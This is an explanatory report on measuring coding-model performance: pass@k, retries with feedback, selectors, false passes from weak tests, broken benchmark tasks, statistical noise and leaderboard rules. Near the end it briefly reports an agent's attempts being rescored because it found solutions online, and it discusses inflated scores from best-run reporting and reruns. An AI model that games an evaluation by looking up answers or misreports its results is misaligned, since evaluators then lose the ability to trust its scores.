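If two methods start from different first attempts, their final scores may differ for reasons unrelated to feedback. Comparing only the share of failures that each recovers doesn't solve this, because the method with better first attempts has harder tasks left to retry. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash eventually passed 24.8% of the task runs it retried and GLM-5.3 passed 27.6%, but the two models were retrying different failures. *FeedbackEval* (2025) avoids the problem by giving every model the same faulty code to repair.

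Retries with feedback can use more tokens than the same number of independent retries because their prompts are longer. Arimbur reports that Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of HumanEval by self-repair with 112,000 tokens, against 90.9% by resampling with 231,000. But self-repair stopped at the first passing program, while the resampling total appears to cover all five programs for each of the 164 problems, or about 280 tokens per program. If resampling had also stopped at the first passing program, and its first attempts had succeeded as often as self-repair's, it would have needed at most 276 programs and about 78,000 tokens, which is fewer tokens than self-repair used. Self-repair also ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

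The feedback setup includes the wording, who or what writes any critique, and how much history the model sees. Yen and colleagues found that replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered success by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but barely changed the coding scores. In their CLBench DKR rankings, some models critiqued their own attempts while others received critiques from GPT-5.2, so those rankings compare pairs of model and critic.

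The stopping rule matters because it needs a way to tell when an attempt has failed. If it uses the hidden tests, their verdict is already feedback, even when the agent sees nothing else. *BackendForge* (2026) measured this on 56 tasks that involve building web services. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved two under the normal rules and seven when it could request a verdict from a hidden checker, without test details. Agents can also stop too soon. On one of those tasks, the agent submitted its work after a ninth failing verdict, although it had checks left.

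## Does one success in many attempts show that a model can do the task?

If the tests are sound, one success shows little more than that the model's success probability p is above zero. After one pass in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. On the two-group benchmark, where p is either 0.9 or 0.1, a task with exactly one pass in five attempts has a 99.9% chance of being a hard one (p = 0.1). Whether such a low p counts as being able to do the task depends on who checks the attempts and on the consequences of a failure.

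### Reach and reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, count a problem as within a model's potential if any of k samples solves it. They argue that average scores can underestimate a model that fails a hard problem a few times but would solve it with more sampling. Counting a single success makes most sense where checking is quick and reliable. A proof checker doesn't accept false proofs, so a valid proof found on the thousandth attempt is as good as one found on the first. A single success also matters when assessing whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer system, because the attacker can keep trying and can see when an attempt has worked.

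Others hold that ability means reliable success. τ-bench uses pass^k for this reason, since a customer service agent gets one chance with each customer. *Beyond Pass@k* (the paper on agent reliability, not the one of the same name on training methods) argues similarly that an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and keeping the best result. But the paper's metric, "reliability@k", doesn't fit this argument. It applies Chen's pass@k formula to whole attempts, so an agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task scores 83% on reliability@5. The engineer's chance of success is the pass@1 of 30%, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.2%.

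The two-group benchmark has a pass@5 of 70.5% and a pass^5 of 29.5%, and recorded runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified show gaps almost as wide. Pass@5 is the success rate of a model combined with a perfect checker, while pass@1 is that of the model alone. A claim that a model "can" do a task after many attempts is therefore incomplete without a description of the checker.

A pass@k score has to be compared with what guessing would achieve in k attempts. On a yes/no question, five coin flips include the right answer 97% of the time, so a high pass@5 would not show that a model can do the task. Random typing has practically no chance of producing a working program. The risk with code is that a plausible but wrong program happens to pass the tests.

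### Can a selector find the successful attempt?

A selector has to choose among a model's attempts without access to the hidden tests. In 2021, the one used with Codex-S achieved only about a sixth of the gain possible with perfect selection. Selectors for coding agents have improved since then, though their results vary widely.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, generated eight patches (proposed code changes) per SWE-bench Verified task with GPT-5.4 nano. Language models acting as critics first rejected patches that looked wrong. Others then compared the remaining patches in pairs and voted, and the system submitted the patch that won the most comparisons. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, chose among three attempts at each task, each from a different model. In their method, a language model scores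 two attempts on a 20-level scale. Each attempt's final score is the average of all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than the most likely level. This reduces ties, which occurred in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench with ordinary scoring.

| System | One attempt | Attempt chosen by selector | Any attempt passes | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
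| Codex-S, 100 samples, HumanEval | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, 8 attempts, SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Three models, 1 attempt each, SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The last column can't be used to rank the selectors, because each chose from a different set of attempts. The 67.0% for GPT-5.4 nano also comes from a separate run. If the eight attempts averaged 69%, the selector would have achieved 74% of the possible gain.

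The 2.1-point gain in the last row is probably real. Picking one of the three attempts at random would give a score with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.1 points, so chance alone would usually produce a smaller gain. But the gain is measured from 76.1%, the average of the three models, and would be smaller if measured from the best model's score.

Choosing well among several attempts can improve the results of weaker models more. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) collected 16 attempts per SWE-bench Verified task from two open-weight models. With Qwen3-32B, picking an attempt at random solved 22.6% of the tasks, and picking a correct attempt whenever there was one solved 51.4%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%.

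More attempts don't make a good one easier to recognize. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with an artificial task in which all but one of the possible answers are correct, but the selector has no information about which one is wrong, so it can't reliably tell a correct answer from the wrong one. Extra information helps. With a fixed set of patches from Qwen3.6-27B, giving the selector more of the repository's code raised its accuracy in comparing a good patch with a bad one from 54% to 59%, and the share of the possible gain it achieved from 24% to 40%.

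Repeated votes from a weak selector are not independent, which limits how much voting can improve its accuracy. If they were independent and each comparison were right 59% of the time, a majority of 101 votes would be right about 97% of the time. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using nine judge calls instead of one barely changed the share of problems solved. On a set of science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine calls raised that share by up to 4.8 points.

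A selector that is allowed to reject every attempt can lower the score. Iyengar studied an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. The score fell to 25.1% when a patch was submitted only if a verifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. The verifier rejected some correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them. With four or more attempts per task, a strict threshold was worth using.

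Some "any attempt" scores also pool attempts by different agents. Kwok and colleagues report that 98.9% of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks have at least one successful attempt somewhere on the leaderboard, and take this as evidence that most models can already solve many tasks. The figure shows that nearly every task can be solved by at least one agent, but not how many tasks any one model would solve with repeated attempts.

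### Wrong programs that pass

If a model can't do any of the tasks in a benchmark, but each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the tests, the model would score about 1% with one attempt per task, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Scores would rise in the same way for a model that occasionally wrote a correct program.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let a model retry HumanEval and MBPP problems until a program passed the benchmark's original tests, then checked that program against the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, passed the original tests but failed the larger set because it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests used only whole numbers, so they did not expose the error.

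Retrying can't fix this, because every new program faces the same weak tests. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the result. Let f be the chance that a wrong program passes, and suppose that every correct program passes. An attempt then passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a correct program after k attempts is

(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^k]

The chance of selecting a correct program from k attempts is the chance that at least one program passes, multiplied by the share of passing programs that are correct. As k grows, the chance that at least one passes approaches 1, but the share that are correct stays the same. The chance of selecting a correct program therefore can't exceed that share, however many attempts the model gets.

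The table applies the formula to the two-group benchmark with f = 0.05 on every task.

| Attempts per task | Tasks counted as solved | Tasks with a correct program submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 84.2% |

The gap grows from 2.5 points to almost 16. About 99% of passing programs are correct on an easy task, but only 69% are on a hard one. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, so a larger share of the passes they add are false. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data and explained it the same way.

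They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. When a correct program counted as +1 and a wrong one as −4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, even with no penalty for generating more programs. With the same values, the best limit in the two-group example would be two, because by the third attempt nearly all the remaining tasks are hard ones, where the expected harm from false passes exceeds the expected benefit from correct programs. But the best limit varies a lot between models. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, false passes increased only slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty for wrong programs was smaller.

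Stroebl's group concludes that a weak model often can't match one attempt by a strong model, however many times it retries. If only 80% of the weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, retrying until one passes can't beat a strong model that is right 85% of the time. This limit applies to retrying with the same weak tests. Better tests would raise it, and the group found that a small set of badly tested tasks caused much of the effect.

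Iyengar's follow-up is compatible with this result, though it measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval's original tests, f was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl's group measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can be lower for a stronger model even when its f is higher. If a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, only about 3% are, because it writes so few wrong programs. A stronger model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, so an evaluator can't measure f on one model and assume that it holds for another.

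Tests taken from real software projects also produce false passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, partly by generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

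Some of these rejections may be unfair. One task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches failed a new test with a password of another type. The reference solution handles that case, but the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention it, so a programmer could reasonably call those patches correct. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests tied too closely to the reference solution, which should limit this problem. The 20% is best read as an estimate that depends on how strictly one interprets each task.

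### What broken tasks do to the curve

Tests can also reject correct programs. In its February 2026 audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests requiring a particular implementation detail and 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

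A model may pass a task because it has memorized details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of Django had introduced it. Such a pass counts under the benchmark's rules, but it is poor evidence of programming ability.

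OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers identified 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. Another audit, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI's also includes tasks with tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass.

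Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the first count, or 14.4% by the second.

The effect on a pass@k curve depends on the fault:

- **No solution can pass.** The task has p = 0, so even a perfect model's curve levels off below 100%.
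- **The model must guess an unstated detail.** The task has a small p, so the curve keeps rising. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing the right function name, it passes 18% of such tasks within ten attempts and 87% within a hundred. If these tasks make up 20% of a benchmark, guessing adds about 17 points between pass@1 and pass@100.
- **The tests are too weak.** Wrong programs pass, so the curve rises too quickly and too far.

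The first two faults lower p, so the affected tasks look like some of the hardest, and the hardest-looking tasks decide pass@k at large k. Iyengar counted 26 tasks in the 500-task SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems had solved. An evaluator should read the task and the passing program before treating a late success on a task like that as a sign of hidden ability.

### Does training add abilities or only make them reliable?

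The most prominent dispute over what pass@k means concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. This training usually raises pass@1. Yue's group asked whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They used the same prompts and a temperature of 0.6 throughout, and drew up to hundreds or thousands of answers per problem. For code, one comparison tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of it trained on 12,000 programming problems on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The starting model in the coding tests had already been trained to follow instructions, so those results concern the effect of adding reinforcement learning, not the abilities of a raw base model.

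The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 fell.

Both can happen if, to take invented numbers, training raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 on 80% of tasks but lowers it from 0.02 to 0.001 on the other 20%.

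| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| After training | 48.0% | 80.2% | 84.5% |

The trained model is twice as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it has become much less likely to find the rare solutions to the hardest tasks.

The original models could have reached some correct answers by guessing. A mathematics answer is often a single number, so a model can reach it through faulty reasoning, and a model that gives more varied answers gets more right by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME 2024 contest, the figures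 were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of the GSM8K successes, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

They didn't do the same for code because they considered it nearly impossible to pass every unit test by guessing. The evidence on false passes weakens that argument. If each attempt had a 1% chance of a false pass, a model given 128 attempts would pass the tests for 72% of the tasks it can't do. The larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reduce this risk but don't remove it. Reading a sample of the rare passing programs would be a better check.

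Yue's group goes further and claims that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the original models. One piece of evidence is that the original models gave high probability to the trained models' answers, but this test used only two AIME problems. The claim also depends on what "existed" means. Since p is almost never exactly 0, it is more useful to ask how often the original model finds a solution. Pass@256 roughly counts the tasks with p above 1/256, or 0.4%. A fall in pass@256 means that training has pushed some tasks below that level without necessarily making them impossible.

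Later results show that the crossover can be avoided. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at the limit of what a model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue's group had already found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before, so the result only partly answers them. The gain may come from the teacher and not from the reinforcement learning.

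The comparison of four training methods on programming problems, described in the section on temperature, challenges this view more directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher raised average pass@100, and rewarding varied programs raised it more. Results for agents are mixed. After 32 attempts, Tmax-9B kept the lead from its extra training on only one of two benchmarks.

The evidence as of late 2026 supports a narrower claim than the one Yue's group made. It suggests that reinforcement learning often improves a model's reliability more than it expands the range of problems the model can solve. Training can also shrink that range by making the model's answers too similar, depending on the training method, the problems and the value of k. Even when the range stays the same, raising the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.01 to 0.9 is a large gain for anyone who can't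 check a hundred attempts.

### Can retries make up for a smaller or compressed model?

Making a model smaller could reduce how reliably it solves tasks, the range of tasks it can solve, or both. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) tested this by giving smaller and compressed models up to 50 attempts at each programming task. Their selector ran each program on visible tests and picked the one with the highest average log-probability among those that passed. They then used separate hidden tests to check whether the chosen program was correct.

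The cleanest comparison is between two versions of the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, one with its weights stored at 16 bits each and the other with them compressed to about one bit each.

| Benchmark | One attempt, 16-bit | One attempt, one-bit | Any of 50 correct, 16-bit | Any of 50 correct, one-bit | One-bit attempts needed to match one 16-bit attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 85.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 2 |
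| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 68.9% | 88.6% | 87.3% | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 14.6% | 34.3% | 35.4% | 2 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 19.2% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 2 |

Compression lowered the model's score by 2 to 8 points with one attempt but by almost nothing with 50. It made the model less reliable without noticeably reducing the range of problems it could solve, so a few retries, with the answers checked, were enough to recover the loss.

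Retries also helped a model that was smaller but not compressed. On MBPP+, four attempts gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder 83% of the improvement it got from 50, and eight gave it 93%. With eight attempts it scored 77.8%, almost the same as the 77.9% that the 32-billion-parameter version scored with one. The smaller model also finished sooner, because the hardware could generate its eight programs in parallel. This result is useful for someone choosing a model to run on a laptop, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally able, since the larger one would also improve with retries.

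The share of tasks solved within 50 attempts was 5.7 percentage points lower for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 32-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.4 points lower on BigCodeBench.

These gains also depend on good visible tests. For BigCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues let the selector see some of the benchmark's own tests, which is more help than most users would have. A 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.3% of the tasks with one attempt and 67.9% with 50 attempts and the visible tests. When the model wrote its own tests, 50 attempts raised the score only to 53.5%, a third of the improvement. Many correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on those tests, so no selector relying on the results could have told them apart.

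## How can a real difference between models be told from noise?

Many comparisons between models depend on a gap of a few points. Bjarnason and colleagues give the example of an agent whose score rises from 31% to 33% after a change. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs of the unchanged agent has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the two scores would be at least 2 points apart about a third of the time.

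### Noise from attempts and noise from tasks

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = variance from sampling answers + variance from the choice of questions

Wang calls the first part prediction noise and the second data noise. With one attempt per task, these are the within-task and between-task variances used in the intraclass correlation. Using five attempts per task changes both. The table gives the variance per task for the two-group benchmark.

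| Score | From sampling attempts | From the choice of tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| pass@5 | 0.121 | 0.087 | 0.208 |

Dividing these by the 500 tasks and taking the square root gives the standard errors. For pass@1, the standard error is 1.3 points from sampling, 1.8 from the choice of tasks and 2.2 in total. For pass@5, the corresponding figures are 1.6, 1.3 and 2.0.

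Retries raise the first part here because the result on a hard task is much less predictable when the chance of success is 41%, as it is with five attempts, than when it is 10%, as it is with one. They lower the second part because the gap between the two groups' chances of success shrinks from 80 percentage points to 59. On a benchmark where half the tasks had p = 0.1 and the other half were impossible, five attempts would raise both parts.

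Running more attempts per task reduces only the noise from variation in a model's answers to the same task. It doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks, but evaluators can ignore that noise when only the tested tasks matter. Wang's examples include a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

If two models attempt different sets of tasks, one may score higher because its tasks were easier. Giving both models the same tasks removes much of this problem. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

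Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy usually do. A statistical test that ignores this overlap, called an unpaired test, treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. A paired test uses the difference on each task.

The next table shows how large a gap must be to be significant at the usual 5% level. The HumanEval column gives Wang's figures for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy. The other column compares the two-group benchmark's model with one that has p = 0.15 instead of 0.1 on the hard tasks. In that column, "averaged" means ten attempts per task.

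| Test | HumanEval, 164 tasks | Two-group benchmark, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points | 6.2 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 8 points | 5.0 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 8 points | 3.9 points |
| Paired, averaged | 2–4 points | 1.3 points |

The true gap in the second example is 2.5 points, so only the last method would usually find it. Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing cancels most of the effect of task difficulty, and averaging then removes most of the remaining noise.

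With one attempt per task, a paired test compares the number of tasks that only agent A solved with the number that only agent B solved. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't affect the result. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, A alone solves 70 and B alone solves 55. A leads by 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points. Dividing this lead by the square root of the 125 tasks on which the agents differ gives 15/√125 = 1.34, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

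Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who don't have task-level results. For two models with similar accuracy a on N tasks, the standard error of the difference with one attempt per task is roughly √(a(1 − a)/N). This formula fitted most of the benchmarks in the study, which covered more than 100,000 pairs of models. At 50% accuracy, the estimated standard error on SWE-bench Verified is 2.2 points, so a gap would need to be about 4.4 points to be significant. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, it would need to be about 12 points.

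How much averaging helps depends on whether the noise comes mostly from variation between answers or from the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between answers was larger at temperature 0.8 and the choice of questions mattered more at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. Averaging helps most with closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and tested them on SWE-bench Verified during training. With one answer per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised it to 3.5.

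A leaderboard can't show the noise in every comparison with one error bar per model, because that noise depends on which two models are compared. Wang proposes that leaderboards publish their task-level results, ideally with several attempts per task, so that readers can make the paired comparisons they need.

### How many runs are enough?

A gap that just reaches significance is a poor target for planning an experiment. If the true gap is exactly as large as the threshold, about half of all experiments will miss it. Bjarnason's group therefore calculates how many runs would detect a true difference 80% of the time. For two agents whose scores have the same standard deviation σ between runs and a true difference Δ, the number of runs per agent is

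n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, n is 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The table gives the paper's results for the lowest, reported median and highest standard deviations.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
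| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At σ = 1.5, detecting a 1-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified would take 36,000 attempts, compared with 9,000 for a 2-point difference. For the 2-point difference, raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs per agent from 9 to 15.

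The smallest entries in the table are too low because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ, and a standard deviation can't be estimated from one run's total. When σ has to be estimated from the same experiment, the entry of 9 runs rises to about 10, and the smallest entries rise by a larger proportion.

Task-level results give a much better estimate of σ than run totals do. Wang's example has five runs of 100 questions, each with p = 0.5. Estimating the variance from the run totals is very imprecise because there are only five of them. Calculating the variance for each question and then averaging uses all 500 results, and the resulting estimate has about 500 times less variance than the one from the totals. An evaluator can therefore make a few runs, estimate σ this way and then decide how many more to make.

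The run-count formula leaves out the noise from the choice of tasks, because every run in Bjarnason's study used the same 500. Suppose agent B's success probability is 0.3 higher than A's on 267 tasks and 0.3 lower on the other 233. B's true lead on this benchmark is 2 points, and enough runs would establish it. But if the 500 tasks are a random sample from a larger population, the lead still has a 95% margin of error of ±2.6 points. B might be no better than A on another 500 tasks, and more runs would not reduce that uncertainty.

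The formula also leaves out differences between training runs and between computer systems, because a team that reruns one model on the same machines changes neither.

### Does pass@k give less stable rankings?

Hariri and colleagues tested how many attempts per problem it takes for a ranking of models to stop changing. They gave 11 models 80 attempts at each problem in four small mathematics contests, then resampled the results many times and recorded how many attempts it took for the ranking to match a reference ranking and keep matching it.

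On the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), rankings by average accuracy settled after an average of 44.2 attempts per problem, while the best pass@k ranking took 69.5. On the 2025 Brown University contest (BrUMO), the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2024, pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 attempts. On AIME 2025, even average accuracy didn't settle according to the paper's main text, although a figure caption states that it did.

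A ranking settles only when all 11 positions match the reference, so two nearly equal models that keep swapping places count as a failure even if the rest of the order is correct. Kendall correlation is less strict, and for rankings by average accuracy it was already above 0.9 on all four contests after ten attempts. A simulation in the same paper shows why exact order takes so long. With two artificial models whose true averages were 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems, the better one came out ahead only 84% of the time after 80 attempts per problem. Reaching 95% required about 199 attempts per problem.

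A more basic objection is that the comparison with pass@k favors average accuracy, because the reference ranking was itself based on average accuracy over all 80 attempts. The test therefore measured how quickly each metric approached that ranking. If the true order by pass@8 is different, even a perfectly precise pass@8 ranking would never match the reference, and the test would count the mismatch as instability.

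Models can easily rank differently on average accuracy and on pass@k. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B's average accuracy is 50% and A's is 10%, but A has the higher pass@k when k is seven or more. Wang concludes that pass@k at a large k is the more meaningful score when a reliable verifier is available. In the simulation by Hariri's group, all the metrics eventually agreed on one order, so the slower convergence there reflects noise. On the real contests, noise and a true difference in order could both have contributed.

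A fairer test would compare each metric with its own value after many attempts. The two-group benchmark suggests that the metrics could then differ little. With ten attempts per task, the model with p = 0.15 on hard tasks leads the one with p = 0.1 by 7.6 points on pass@10, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and by 2.5 points on average accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.63. Both leads are about four standard deviations. Average accuracy remains a sensible default for ranking models that will get one attempt. Someone who plans to use ten attempts and a good verifier should still rank by pass@10 and collect enough attempts to measure it well.

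### Reporting the best run

An evaluator who runs the whole benchmark several times and publishes only the highest score overstates the model's performance, and the bias grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs exceeds the mean by 1.54 standard deviations on average, or 2.3 points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

| Runs made | Average excess of the best run | At σ = 1.5 points |
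|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points |

In five of the configurations that Bjarnason's group tested with the R2E-Gym scaffold, the best of the ten runs was 2.1 to 2.9 points above the mean. Reporting only the best run would inflate these scores by about as much as the improvements of 2 to 3 points that the group warns may be noise.

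The comparison becomes especially unfair when a team compares the best of many runs of its own agent with a single run of the baseline. If the team runs its agent ten times and the two agents are equally good, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the team's agent will appear to win 91% of the time.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues addressed a similar problem in 2019, when researchers often tried many training settings and reported only the best result. They recommended reporting the expected best score for each number of trials, so that readers could see how much of an improvement came from a larger search. The same approach works for whole runs. An evaluator with ten recorded runs can average the best score from each possible group of three, and readers can compare that average with another agent's expected best of three.

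It is hard to measure how often developers publish a lucky run, because the necessary records are often missing. Bjarnason's group complains that papers too rarely state how many runs are behind a score. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), SWE-bench did not require submitters to disclose how they obtained their results. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a score came from a typical run or the best of several.

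Omitted tasks are easier to trace. When the research group Epoch AI evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified, it leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, which it expects to have a negligible effect. It also lists other developers' exclusions. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though it used all 500 for later releases. Omissions could have a larger effect than Epoch expects from its own, since a score of 75% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

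### What leaderboards require

Live leaderboards for coding agents differ in how many attempts they ask for and how they show uncertainty.

| Leaderboard | Attempts | Result shown |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all systems | One submitted answer per task, which a system may have chosen from several attempts | Share of tasks solved |
| SWE-bench Bash Only | Every model uses the same simple agent | Share of tasks solved |
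| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | At least five per task | Average score with a margin |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Princeton | Varies, with the number of runs listed | Average score with the lowest and highest run |

The SWE-bench team marks the entries it ran or checked itself, and its default view of the Verified tasks is now Bash Only, in which all models use the same agent. This removes differences between scaffolds, so the view is better suited to comparing models. The team set the temperature to 0 for models that allow it, but that doesn't make a single run repeatable.

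Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* calls the range from the lowest run score to the highest a confidence interval. Adding runs can only widen this range or leave it unchanged, whereas a confidence interval for the average usually narrows. An agent with similar scores on two runs would therefore seem more precisely measured than if it had been run ten times.

Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between attempts. The top two entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard scored 83.8% ± 1.2 and 83.1% ± 1.1. If those margins were calculated the same way, they leave out the uncertainty from testing on fewer than 100 tasks, which adds a standard error of at least 2.5 points to a score of about 84%. Much of that error would cancel in a paired comparison of the two entries, because both faced the same tasks. It would remain if 83.8% were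 used to estimate how often the top agent succeeds at terminal work in general.

Terminal-Bench has the most detailed submission rules of these leaderboards. Entrants upload their results through Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark. According to Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, an entry needs at least five attempts per task, and entrants can't change the time limits or computing resources. Submitted results become public, and entrants generally can't edit or delete them.

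The rule on time limits followed a dispute in September 2025, when Terminal-Bench asked OpenBlock to resubmit results for its agent OB-1 because OpenBlock had changed the limits. OB-1 again had the highest score with the correct limits, so the change had not decided first place. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* later required submissions to include a full record of every passing attempt. An AI judge checks these records, and an attempt scores 0 if the agent found the solution on the internet. The maintainers had already rescored several attempts by another agent, ForgeCode, for that reason.

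The rules for version 2.1 still have two gaps. The listed requirements don't make entrants upload every run, so an entrant could submit the best of several. Entrants may also combine several sets of results, and Harbor gives "rerun failed tasks" as one reason to do so. It doesn't specify whether "failed" includes wrong answers as well as crashes, or whether the new attempts replace the old ones. Replacing every failed attempt with one new attempt would turn pass@1 into pass@2 and raise the score on the two-group benchmark from 50% to 59%.

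### Rerunning attempts after a system failure

Rerunning an attempt is justified if, for example, a server crashed before the agent started work, because that failure doesn't reflect the agent's ability. But an evaluator who checks only the failed attempts for technical reasons to rerun them gives the agent extra chances. If the evaluator wrongly blamed the system for a tenth of the failures on the two-group benchmark, rerunning those 25 attempts would add 4.5 solved tasks on average, or 0.9 points.

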